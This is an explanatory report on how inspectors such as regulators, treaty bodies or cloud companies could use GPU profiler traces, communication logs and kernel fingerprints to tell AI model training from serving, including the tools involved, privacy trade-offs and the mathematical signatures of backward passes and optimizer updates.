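# Using GPU profiler traces to tell AI training from AI serving

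## What a GPU trace records and what an inspector wants to learn from it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at the same time. Large AI models run on thousands of GPUs, which do two jobs, training and serving. In training, a developer creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. In serving (also known as inference), the weights stay the same and the model answers its users. The same machines can do both jobs.

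A profiler is software that records what a program does while it runs. It can output a trace, a time-ordered list of the pieces of work a GPU did, with a name, a start time and a duration for each. Engineers use traces to find out why a program is slow. An inspector might be able to use them to tell whether a GPU was training an AI model or serving one, since training makes a GPU do certain things that serving does not require. "Inspector" here means whoever must judge from the records, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a cloud company. The inspected party is the company or state whose work is in question and which controls some or all of the software on the machines.

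### How work reaches a GPU

An ordinary processor in the same server, called the host, runs the main program and sends tasks to the GPU. Each task is a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU in many parallel threads. Developers seldom write kernels themselves. Instead, they write mathematical steps, such as "multiply these two matrices", in a framework like PyTorch or JAX. Each step is a framework operation, which the framework turns into one or more kernels. A single kernel can also do the work of several operations, in which case it is called a fused kernel.

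Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 1)* (2026) follows one matrix multiplication down this chain. The Python call reaches a general PyTorch routine for multiplication, which passes it to a narrower one for two-dimensional matrices. The host then checks how much of the chip the kernel could occupy and launches it. The GPU runs a kernel whose name begins "ampere_bf16_s16816gemm". Someone who knows the naming conventions can read from this the chip generation (Ampere), the number format (bf16) and the operation ("gemm", short for general matrix multiplication).

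The host does not wait for one kernel to finish before it launches the next, so a trace usually has two lanes, one for the host's launches and one for the GPU's work. Gaps in the GPU lane can simply mean that the GPU is waiting for the host. When Hugging Face multiplied matrices of 64 rows and columns, the GPU was busy for 23 microseconds (millionths of a second) while the host spent 2.3 milliseconds on preparation; with 4,096 rows and columns, the two times were nearly equal. Kernel durations also vary because the GPU's clock speed and temperature change, so an inspector cannot rely on exact duration to identify a kernel. One kernel, run repeatedly on identical data, usually took about 580 microseconds but averaged 1,084 over five runs.

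*ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that records four fields for each kernel: its name, launch time, duration and stream. A stream is a queue of kernels that run in order, though they can overlap with kernels in other streams. None of these fields contains weights, prompts or training data, so a secretive company can share a trace more easily than its code, although kernel names and timings may still reveal something about a model's design.

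Inspectors could also use two less detailed kinds of record, hardware counters and telemetry. Hardware counters are tallies the chip keeps, for example of bytes read from memory. Telemetry consists of readings, such as power, temperature and utilisation, that monitoring software takes about once a second.

### What training and serving consist of

Training and serving both involve a forward pass, in which data goes through the model's layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result on, until the last layer gives the model's output.

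Training adds a backward pass. The program compares the output with the right answer, computes an error, and then works from the last layer back to the first to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter that error. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradients for its own weights and one to carry the error to the layer below. A backward pass therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, a rule of thumb that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) relies on heavily.

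The optimizer update then uses the gradients to move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A training step consists of one or more forward and backward passes followed by one update, and a step of a large model launches thousands of kernels. When many GPUs share the work, they usually have to combine their gradients before the update. They do this with a collective operation, a data exchange among a group of GPUs. The most familiar is the all-reduce, which adds up the numbers from every GPU and gives each one the total.

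A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Serving begins with prefill, a single forward pass over all the tokens in the prompt, which involves large matrices and a lot of arithmetic.

The next phase is decode, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time. In the simplest setup, each new token takes another forward pass, so a 500-token answer needs about 500 passes. Each pass does little arithmetic per user but has to read the model's weights from memory again.

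The server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing the entire text for every new token. The cache grows with the answer, and each decode step reads it again.

### A trace of six events

The invented trace below covers one training step of a single-layer toy model, as one GPU in a group might record it. Times are in microseconds.

| Event | Start | Duration | Stream | Kernel name |
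|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 580 | 7 | gemm_bf16_nn |
| 2 | 585 | 40 | 7 | cross_entropy_forward |
| 3 | 630 | 60 | 7 | cross_entropy_backward |
| 4 | 695 | 585 | 7 | gemm_bf16_tn |
| 5 | 1,285 | 250 | 20 | allreduce_sum |
| 6 | 1,540 | 300 | 7 | adam_update |

The trace shows one training step. The GPU first multiplies a batch of data by the weights, which is the forward pass. A short kernel then compares the result with the right answers and computes the error, commonly measured by cross-entropy. Another short kernel starts the backward pass, and a second matrix multiplication produces the gradients. On a separate stream, the GPU adds its gradients to those from neighbouring GPUs. Finally, Adam, a widely used optimizer, updates the weights. The step ends at 1,840 microseconds, and in a real run event 1 would then repeat with the next batch.

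If the same layer were serving users, event 1 would recur without events 2 to 6, perhaps with a small kernel in between to choose the next token. Events 1 and 4 are both matrix multiplications, last almost equally long, and have names that differ by one letter, so an inspector shown only one of them could not safely say which job it belonged to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general point that large training runs and other AI work are hard to tell apart at the chip because both consist of basic arithmetic. An inspector therefore has to look at which kernels occur together, in what order, and how the pattern repeats. The kernel names in this example are helpful, but a party that writes its own kernels can call them anything.

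### Why anyone needs to know

Several proposals would register, limit or forbid large training runs and leave serving largely alone. Each needs some way to tell the two apart, though some emphasize this more than others.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) needs to identify workloads mainly to decide which chips must log their weights. His scheme doesn't use kernel traces. Instead, the chip's built-in software copies the weights in memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of them, and the owner must later show which training run produced those weights. But AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip is training a neural network or doing an exempt job. He concluded that until someone finds one, some chips would have to go without logging, and the guarantee would cover only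 chips the owner had opened to monitoring. He was less concerned about serving, because an inspector could take a snapshot of a served model's weights and check their origin in much the same way.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring cloud companies to routinely classify customers' AI work as design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning a finished model) or deployment. Customers would declare what they are doing, and the cloud company would check the declaration with an automatic classifier that uses data such as the hardware rented, power use and network traffic. People would follow up the doubtful cases. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible, but earlier classifiers had an error rate of about 5% on related tasks, which may be too high when false alarms are passed to a regulator.

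*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which deals with rules between states, also starts from a declaration. The operator states whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. System software that both sides trust then checks this against the code and the running program. In another design, which is closer to trace reading, devices on the network cables would record random samples of the traffic, including the kernels on their way to the GPUs, and an inspector would try to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared code. Baker and colleagues call that last step "an unsolved problem".

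The most restrictive of these plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using existing models. The first task of its chip monitoring is to tell inference from training, but the inspector must also estimate how large a run is, because the rules depend on its size. A workload identified as serving may still need further checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses screening what served models read and write, in case someone is using them for forbidden research.

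Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could read all the code without much new technology, but governments may come to guard AI code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Power readings are far less intrusive, but a determined state might defeat them by running its training 20% slower to make it resemble inference. A kernel trace gives more detail than a power meter and exposes less than source code. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that if states trust no such intermediate method, they will fall back on full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips, which would also end the benefits of serving.

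None of these proposals is law. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023, came closest. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and began the process of making rules for cloud companies to report large runs by foreign customers. As Heim and colleagues noted, it did not say how the government would verify what developers reported. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. No rule in force in late 2026 appears to require data centres to show whether their machines are training or serving, but the evidence is thin. It comes from the makers of WorkloadTruth, a tool that classifies GPU jobs, who state that no regulation requires such monitoring. They offer the tool for companies' internal use, such as catching training jobs billed as cheap inference. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that rules on data-centre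 computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### Cloud customers and data-centre owners

How useful a trace is depends on who controls the machine that made it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a cloud customer, who controls the programs it runs but not the hardware, the host's operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. The cloud company controls those, so it can act as a witness and has some records that the customer can't reach.

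A kernel trace may not be among those records. The ARGUS collector runs inside the training process, which it enters through settings the program reads at start-up. A cluster's owner can arrange that easily, but a cloud company might need the customer's agreement. Heim and colleagues report that cloud companies generally cannot inspect their customers' code and data, by design. Customers can also split a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a harmless fragment. Detecting this requires each company to recognise its own fragment as training.

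The data-centre owner controls the host, the drivers, the profiler and the disk that holds the finished trace. Without some safeguard beyond the owner's control, the trace is only the owner's account of what it did. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware that prevents an owner from switching off or forging even simple power and temperature readings. A kernel trace depends on more software, so it needs at least as much protection. The treaty proposals mostly concern this harder case, in which the owner is also the party being inspected. A good deal of domestic regulation might too, because some leading AI companies run their own data centres.

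### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have tested whether an inspector can tell training from serving by reading kernel traces. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a language model review kernel logs for signs of camouflage, but adds that someone would first have to build a dataset of permitted and forbidden workloads. The closest experiment is sept-usc's *Wave*, code for a paper accepted at the 2026 ASPLOS conference, which distinguishes one kind of serving from another. Wave reads hardware counters kernel by kernel. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy, at an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300%, so one second of work takes 13 to 54 seconds.

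Researchers have done more with coarser signals. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari had tested a classifier that uses only telemetry against 20 families of disguise. It was right 98.2% of the time over the whole collection, but only 43–87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads when it had not seen them before. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested four disguises, including one that splits up the optimizer update, on 17 models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined training that runs as a second process alongside declared serving.

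Rahman and Tajdari argue that a method that works with so little information will also work with more. For kernel traces, this is true only if the additional information has not been falsified, and the inspected party's own software may have written it. Most knowledge of how training and serving look in a trace comes from engineers who were studying their own programs and had nothing to hide.

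## Choosing which records to collect

Several tools can record a GPU's work, and the same program can produce very different records depending on the tool and its settings. An inspector who asks only for "a trace" lets the inspected party decide how much to include.

### Annotations

An annotation is a label that a programmer puts around a stretch of code. PyTorch has its own tool for adding labels, and NVIDIA's NVTX works in any program. Each label appears in the trace with a start time and a duration. According to the *User Guide* for Nsight Systems, an NVIDIA profiler, it also projects NVTX labels onto the GPU's timeline, so a reader can see which kernels the host launched under each label. Annotations add almost no overhead and make a long trace much easier to navigate.

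These labels are weak evidence, though, because a programmer can write anything in them. OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX on GPUs with XProf and ML Diagnostics* contains a function named "train_step" that only multiplies a matrix by itself, with no backward pass and no weights to update. AMD's *PyTorch profiling tutorial (quick start)* (2026) also has a "train_step", which runs a forward and a backward pass but leaves out the optimizer update, so the weights never change. These shortcuts are harmless in a profiling tutorial, but an inspector who relied on the labels would count both programs as training.

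### How the PyTorch profiler links an operation to a kernel

The PyTorch profiler records host and GPU activity at the same time. On the host, it logs each framework operation's name, thread, start time and duration. For the GPU, it uses CUPTI, an NVIDIA library that reports activity in programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU computing platform. A component called Kineto manages the recording and merges the host and GPU records into one file.

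NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel9*, the reference page for CUPTI's kernel record, lists the kernel's name, its start and end in nanoseconds, the GPU and stream it ran on, and its grid and block sizes. A block is a group of threads that work together, and the grid size is the number of blocks. The record has no field for the shapes of the matrices, meaning their numbers of rows and columns. Those come only from the host's side, so the profiler has to connect each kernel to the operation behind it. It does this with two sets of ID numbers, as NVIDIA's *Usage* chapter in the CUPTI manual and PyTorch's *Profiler Integration* (2025) explain. With invented numbers, a matrix multiplication goes like this:

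1. The program calls the multiplication. PyTorch logs the start of an operation named "aten::mm", and Kineto puts an ID for it, say 41, on a stack that CUPTI keeps for that host thread.
2. The operation asks CUDA to launch a kernel. CUPTI records this launch and gives it a correlation ID, say 907. Because 41 is still on the stack, CUPTI also writes a short record that pairs 41 with 907.
3. The GPU runs the kernel, perhaps some milliseconds later. The kernel's record also carries the number 907.
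4. The operation finishes on the host, and Kineto takes 41 off the stack.
5. Kineto later follows the numbers from the kernel to the launch and from the launch to the operation, and writes the link into the trace file.

Trace viewers draw an arrow from the host's launch call to the kernel. AMD's GPUs use different launch calls, but AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* describes the same arrows.

With this link, an inspector can trace a kernel with a meaningless name to a named operation with known input shapes. The inspector can also compare two records of the same event, one from PyTorch and one from CUPTI. A kernel with no linked operation may come from code that bypassed PyTorch, which can be innocent but is worth asking about.

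Much of the useful detail is off by default in PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020), including input shapes, memory use, call stacks (the file and line of code behind each operation) and estimates of the amount of arithmetic. Recording shapes slows the program somewhat because the profiler temporarily holds on to the data arrays, which can block some optimizations and cause extra copying. Call stacks make the files much larger, and AMD advises against recording them for large runs.

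The profiler runs inside the program it records, so someone who controls that program has to start the profiler. A trace may also lack GPU events for an innocent reason. If CUPTI is unavailable, PyTorch falls back on older code that puts GPU times in its summary table but not in the trace file.

### Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute

Nsight Systems records a program without changes to its code and usually without administrator rights. It captures kernel names, times and streams, and the host's CUDA calls. It doesn't need PyTorch, so it also works on serving software written in another framework. However, it shows input shapes only if the program supplies them as annotations.

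Two Nsight Systems settings matter a lot to an inspector. The first determines which programs are recorded. Even the "system-wide" option covers only CUDA programs that the same user launched after recording began, so it would miss a training job that started yesterday or under another account. The second controls how Nsight Systems records CUDA graphs, which are prepared sequences of kernels that the host launches with a single call. Serving software often uses them for decode. By default, where the system supports it, Nsight Systems records a whole graph as one event, without showing the kernels inside. An inspector can choose to record each kernel separately, though NVIDIA warns that this may slow the program significantly.

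Tracing generally has fairly low overhead. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Usage* chapter puts it well below the overhead of reading hardware counters, and adds that it depends on how densely a program uses the GPU. Tracing short kernels with many blocks can add a lot of overhead. CUPTI also has a serial mode, which makes kernels run one at a time. An inspector should avoid it because it would remove any overlap between calculation and communication.

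Newer chips reduce the overhead of tracing further. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can timestamp kernels in hardware, and Nsight Systems has used hardware tracing by default where possible since version 2025.6.1 (NVIDIA, *Nsight Systems 2025.6.1 Desktop-Server (x86-64|Arm SBSA) Release Announcement*). CUPTI's hardware method doesn't work when the GPU is in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner, or when several virtual machines share the GPU. In those cases, inspectors have to use software tracing.

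Nsight Compute reads hardware counters one kernel at a time. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that the chip can collect only some counters at once, so the tool may have to run a kernel several times. It saves the memory the kernel can access, then restores any changes before each rerun. This can slow a program drastically, and some kernels that depend on a reply from the host hang. Reading counters also often requires more permissions than tracing. According to NVIDIA's *Limitations*, from the CUDA 11.0 documentation, ordinary users could trace kernels on desktop systems, but only administrators could read counters. Nsight Compute is therefore best kept for a few disputed kernels.

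An inspector can't easily run several of these tools at once as a cross-check. NVIDIA recommends that every tool subscribe to CUPTI before it records, and CUPTI allows only one subscriber at a time. If the company's own profiler is already running, the inspector's tool will get an error. The two would have to run at different times, so they would not record the same activity.

### Communication logs and XProf

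NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, can write a text log if the user turns it on. At more detailed settings, the log lists each call with the type of exchange, the amount and format of the data, and the number of GPUs in the group. It records the host's requests, so it doesn't show how long the GPUs took to carry them out. The log is most useful alongside a kernel trace covering the same minutes.

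XProf is the usual profiler for JAX and for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A TPU trace contains no CUDA kernels, and its events are named after operations as the compiler arranged them. OpenXLA describes two ways to record. The program can start and stop XProf itself, or an engineer can request a capture while the job is running. Requesting a capture would suit an inspector, who could choose when to record. But the developer has to enable this in the program beforehand, and in Google's managed version the job also needs a special label, open network ports and an account with access to storage.

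| Source | Layer | What an event carries | Access needed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Programmer's code | Label, start, duration | Changes to the code | Almost none |
| PyTorch profiler | Framework and GPU | Operation and kernel names, times, streams, links; optional shapes and call stacks | Control of the program | Moderate; more with shapes and stacks |
| Nsight Systems | CUDA calls and GPU | Kernel names, times, streams; any annotations | Ability to launch the program | Usually small; more for kernels inside graphs |
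| Nsight Compute | Inside single kernels | Counter readings, grid and block sizes | Often administrator rights | Large |
| NCCL log | Communication library | Type of exchange, data size and format, group size | Control of the program's settings | Small at low detail |
| XProf | Framework and chip | Operation names and times | Program enabled for capture, network access | Mostly during capture |

### What to ask for first

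For a program written in PyTorch, an inspector should first ask for a PyTorch profiler trace that records host activity, GPU activity and input shapes, but not call stacks. It is the only record in the table that normally contains operations, shapes and kernels and links them to each other. Call stacks would expose the company's code and do little to help distinguish training from serving. For other programs on NVIDIA chips, the best substitute is an Nsight Systems trace that lists every kernel in a graph separately. A communication log from the same period takes little extra effort to collect and is worth adding.

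The request should also specify the recording window. PyTorch lets the user record some steps and skip others. AMD's tutorial skips ten steps, warms up for five, records three and then repeats the cycle once, so it records six steps in a run of 100. The programmer decides what the profiler counts as a step. If a step is a single pass, and many passes precede each optimizer update, a three-step window could miss the update. It would be safer for the inspector to choose the starting time and ask for a continuous recording that covers many repetitions.

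The inspector should also ask for the profiler's settings. PyTorch lets a program turn GPU recording off and on partway through, and add its own notes to the trace file. A note that reads "inference job" is no better evidence than an annotation.

### What a trace reveals about a model

A company may well refuse to hand over such a trace. McDougall, Davies and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* that the most widely used models are closed, and that outsiders can't work out from the public interface how those models use the hardware. A trace with shapes would reveal much of that.

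Suppose a trace shows an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix multiplied by a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix, and in later passes only the 8,192 changes. Then 8,192 is probably the number of tokens in the batch, and 4,096 is the width of the model, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between layers.

A reader can also infer other properties of the model from the trace. If the same group of kernels repeats 40 times in a forward pass, the model probably has 40 layers. In a common design, the number of weights in a layer is about 12 times the square of the layer's width, so a 40-layer model with a width of 4,096 has about 12 × 40 × 4,096², or 8 billion, weights. The kernel names often include the number format. If each GPU instead multiplied by a 4,096 × 2,048 matrix and the communication log listed groups of eight, a reader could guess that eight GPUs shared each layer, since 8 × 2,048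 equals the full matrix's 16,384 columns. Companies guard these choices because getting them right can take many expensive experiments.

### Ways to disclose less

The simplest remedy is to leave out the shapes, but a reader can still work out some dimensions from kernel names and grid sizes. The full name of the kernel in Hugging Face's example from the previous section includes "128x256". This is the size of the tile, the piece of the output matrix that one block of threads usually computes. An output of 4,096 × 4,096 needs 32 tiles in one direction and 16 in the other. CUPTI records the grid size, so a reader who sees a grid of 32 × 16 can multiply 32 by 128 to get 4,096. This calculation doesn't work for some newer kernels, which give each block several tiles, but a company that wants to hide its dimensions would also have to remove the grid sizes and disguise the kernel names.

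Leaving out tensor shapes would deprive the inspector of a lot of evidence. Shapes distinguish a pass over thousands of tokens from a pass over a handful, which is one of the main differences between training and decode. The inspector can also use them to estimate how much arithmetic the program did. Without them, the inspector has to rely more on durations, which vary from run to run. A compromise would be to replace each dimension with a letter, using the same letter wherever that dimension recurs. The inspector could still see that a later multiplication produced a matrix of the same shape as the weights, as happens when a backward pass computes gradients. The actual sizes, which would reveal the scale of the run, would stay hidden.

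Another option is to export only a summary. PyTorch can produce a table that groups events by operation and gives the number of calls and the time each took. If the operation names are accurate, the table may be enough to identify training, because backward operations and optimizer updates would appear in it. If they aren't, the inspector has little other evidence, since the table doesn't show the order of events or which kernel belonged to which operation. It also doesn't show whether a few backward passes were spread over an hour or came in a single burst.

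The inspected party could instead send the full trace to a neutral machine, which would run an agreed classifier and release only the result. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, could let both sides trust such a machine. The chip encrypts the data in memory so the machine's operator can't read it. It also computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that only that chip holds. Both sides could read the classifier's code beforehand and check that the signed fingerprint matches that code.

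Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built private AI services on this kind of hardware. The largest models don't fit in a single protected area, but a trace classifier could be small enough to fit. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that outsiders can't easily audit the chips themselves, which would matter a great deal between rival states.

Even with perfect hardware, the inspector would get a verdict of "serving" without the evidence behind it, so nobody outside could spot a mistake or apply a better method later. The company could keep the full trace and give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would at least allow both sides to reopen a case. The signature also proves only which classifier ran, not that the trace was genuine when it arrived. No test of such a classifier has been published, so there is no good estimate yet of how often the verdict would be wrong.

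### Penrose

McDougall and colleagues designed a system called Penrose for a different purpose. Chip designers want to know how customers use their GPUs, but customers don't want to reveal what they run. Penrose shows designers combined statistics for each program without revealing whose machines ran it.

Software on the user's machine collects the names of successive kernels, 10,000 at a time. McDougall and colleagues call each such sequence a snippet. The software takes every run of eight consecutive kernels in the snippet and puts it through 100 hash functions, which turn text into numbers that are very hard to reverse. For each function it keeps only the smallest result, so the snippet ends up as 100 numbers. The useful property of this method, called MinHash, is that two snippets with many eight-kernel runs in common will also have many of these numbers in common. A server can therefore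 estimate their similarity without seeing a kernel name:

J(A, B) = (number of distinct runs in both A and B) ÷ (number of distinct runs in either)

Penrose treats two snippets as the same program if this figure is above 0.85.

The machine also reads hardware counters for one kernel in every 10,000 and sorts the readings into a histogram. It encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. Under this encryption, Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b), so the server can add up histograms from many users without decrypting them. Only the chip designer has the key, and the designer receives only the totals.

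McDougall and colleagues tested the fingerprints on 154 training and inference programs, with 50 snippets from each. At 10,000 kernels per snippet, about 95% of the programs had no mismatched snippets. At 500 kernels, the figure fell to 77%. Reading counters for one kernel in 10,000 slowed the programs by an average of 0.045%, compared with 7.55% for one in 1,000. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs running up to 2,000 programs, Penrose collected nearly complete data on one counter within a day.

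These results are encouraging, but the test measured only whether Penrose could recognise programs it had already seen, not whether it could sort unfamiliar ones into training and serving. As designed, the system would also be of limited use to an inspector because it hides who ran what. An inspector might learn that a known training program was running somewhere, but not be able to find the machine. Penrose also relies on users following the protocol honestly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could send fake histograms, and suggest that GPUs could sign their counter readings to prevent this.

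An inspector could use these fingerprints without making them anonymous. A company would register the fingerprint of its serving software, and its machines would regularly report new fingerprints, each labeled with the machine it came from. The similarity figure counts each distinct run only once, so it could be quite sensitive to hidden training. Suppose the serving software has 1,000 distinct runs, which repeat many times in a snippet, and a single training step adds 1,000 others. The similarity would drop from 1 to 0.5, well below the threshold, even if the GPU spent most of its time serving.

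For the same reason, the fingerprint couldn't show how much training took place. A mismatch might also come from an ordinary software update, so the inspector would need another record to find out what had changed. Comparing the fingerprint with a library of known training programs would be harder still. McDougall and colleagues propose that developers disguise the kernel names in each program with a secret value, so that outsiders can't guess common kernel sequences. The program would then match its own earlier snippets but nothing in the inspector's library.

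## Recognising a training step

When an inspector reads a trace to find out whether an unfamiliar program was training a model, the best place to start is the mathematics that training requires. Developers can rename and reorder kernels, but any ordinary training method still has to compute a gradient for every weight it changes, which takes matrix multiplications that serving doesn't need.

### Two operations forward, four backward

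Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a matrix X, which has one row per token, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W:

Y = XW

Suppose X has T rows, one per token, and m columns, and W has m rows and n columns. Each number in Y = XW is a sum of m products, which takes m multiplications and about m additions. Y has T × n numbers, so the forward pass takes about 2 × T × m × n operations. The layer has m × n weights, so that is about two operations per weight per token.

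The backward pass starts from dY, a matrix with the same shape as Y. It records how a small change in each number in Y would change the error. The program uses it in two multiplications (the ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places):

dX = dY·Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ·dY

The program passes dX to the layer below and dW to the optimizer. Each weight affects the output for every token, so its gradient is a sum over all the tokens. The gradient for a number in X is a sum over the n numbers in the one row of Y that it affects. The multiplications that produce dX and dW each take 2 × T × m × n operations, the same as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight per token, and the two passes together take six.

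Sending 4,096 tokens through a layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 operations, or 0.55 trillion. The backward pass takes twice as many, 1.10 trillion. *TraceLens* (Jassani, Weisz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AMD tool that applies the same formula to the tensor shapes in a trace.

The multiplication for dW is much better evidence of training than the one for dX. Computing dX looks like a forward pass, since a matrix with one row per token goes in and another comes out. Computing dW sums over the tokens, so the result has the shape of the weight matrix instead. Serving rarely needs a multiplication like this. Some newer attention designs do sum over tokens while serving, but the results are usually much smaller than a weight matrix. Researchers sometimes run a backward pass only to see how a model's input affects its output, which requires dX but not dW and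 leaves the weights unchanged.

The count of six leaves out attention, the part of a language model in which each token draws on information from other tokens, because attention multiplies data from the tokens by other data from the tokens and not by weights. The forward pass needs two matrix products, one to score how relevant each token is to each other token and one to combine the tokens' data according to those scores. FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, saves memory by not storing the table of scores, so the backward pass has to compute it again. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) counts five products in the backward kernel, one to recompute the scores and four for the gradients. The backward pass for attention therefore takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

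### The optimizer update

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The β values set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, η sets the size of the change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a small correction that matters mostly early in training.

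In 32-bit precision, each number takes four bytes. For each weight, the update reads w, g, m and v (16 bytes) and writes back w, m and v (12 bytes), so it moves 28 bytes and does only about a dozen operations. For the 8,192 × 8,192 layer, that makes 1.9 gigabytes of memory traffic and fewer than a billion operations, compared with 1,650 billion operations in the forward and backward passes.

*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) gives the peak speeds of AMD's MI300X GPU as 1.3 quadrillion operations and 5.3 terabytes of memory traffic per second. At those speeds, the layer's three multiplications would take about 1.3 milliseconds and its update would take 0.35 milliseconds. With six times as many tokens, the multiplications would take 7.6 milliseconds, but the update would still take 0.35.

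The formulas are easy to find in a trace of ordinary PyTorch code. In *Speeding up backward pass*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a developer posted the profiler's totals for five training steps. The update appears as "Optimizer.step#AdamW.step" (AdamW is a common variant of Adam), and the table also lists the operations that carry it out:

| Framework operation | Part of the update |
|---|---|
| aten::_foreach_lerp_ | New value of m |
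| aten::_foreach_mul_, aten::_foreach_addcmul_ | New value of v |
| aten::_foreach_sqrt, aten::_foreach_div_, aten::_foreach_add_ | √v̂ + ε |
| aten::_foreach_addcdiv_ | New weights |

"Foreach" means PyTorch applies each operation to a whole list of weight matrices at once. Because these operations run one after another, they read some numbers several times, so they move more than 28 bytes per weight. PyTorch can also do the whole update in a fused kernel, which appears under the operation "aten::_fused_adamw_". The update may then be only a few events long.

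The kernels that foreach operations launch usually have "multi_tensor_apply" in their names, but that name alone is poor evidence of an update. The training trace that Jassani and colleagues analyse has 644 operations in this category. Judging by the totals, 640 of them were "aten::_foreach_copy_", which only copies data.

Some updates also involve a lot of arithmetic. Muon, a newer optimizer, puts the averaged gradients of each weight matrix through a series of matrix multiplications before it changes the weights. A typical version needs ten large multiplications per weight matrix, according to *Dion3* (2026). The X Square Robot Team's *DMuon* (2026) reports that plain versions of Muon take more than twice as long as the forward and backward passes combined, and presents software that brings the time close to AdamW's. Leading developers already use Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a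 large model trained mostly with it, though AdamW still updates some parts, such as the output layer.

An inspector who expects every update to be short could mistake Muon's multiplications for part of a forward pass. Checking the matrix shapes can prevent this. Nearly every large multiplication in serving has a dimension that depends on the number of tokens, but Muon's multiplications don't, because they use only matrices derived from the weights. X Square Robot's software also has a single GPU update each weight matrix, so a trace from one GPU would show updates for only part of the model.

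### Names and order in a PyTorch trace

Autograd, the part of PyTorch that computes gradients, names most backward operations after their forward counterparts. A linear layer with a bias (a constant added to its output) appears as "aten::addmm" in the forward pass and "AddmmBackward0" in the backward pass. The two passes usually run on different host threads. AMD describes a main thread for the forward pass and another, with a name like "pt_autograd_0", for the backward pass. Arrows in the trace viewer link each forward operation to its backward counterpart. In compiled code, a single pair of names, "CompiledFunction" and "CompiledFunctionBackward", can replace many of these, and PyTorch links that pair too.

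The backward versions of attention have names like "flash_attn::_flash_attn_backward" and "aten::_efficient_attention_backward", depending on the library. If genuine, these names are very good evidence of a backward pass, because the kernels beneath them only compute gradients. Another common name is "torch::autograd::AccumulateGrad", the operation that stores a finished gradient with its weight. It appears 583 times per step in the forum table.

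The names of matrix-multiplication kernels are less helpful. On AMD chips they can begin with "Cijk_Alik_Bljk", which gives the order in which the kernel reads the matrices' dimensions. The "nn" or "tn" in some NVIDIA names gives similar information. Backward passes often use a different order from forward passes, but the order also depends on how the program stores its matrices, so it doesn't identify either pass by itself.

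The order of events is harder to disguise than their names, because the backward pass has to start from the error and work down through the model. In a Llama model (Meta's family of openly available language models), a layer's forward pass goes through these steps:

1. One multiplication, or sometimes three, prepares the data for attention.
2. An attention kernel runs.
3. Another multiplication processes the result.
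4. Two multiplications, the "gate" and "up" projections, expand the data to a greater width.
5. The "down" projection brings it back to the original width.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. Since the layers are usually identical, it can be hard to tell from shapes alone that layer 80 came before layer 79, but the reversed order of operations within each layer is easy to see.

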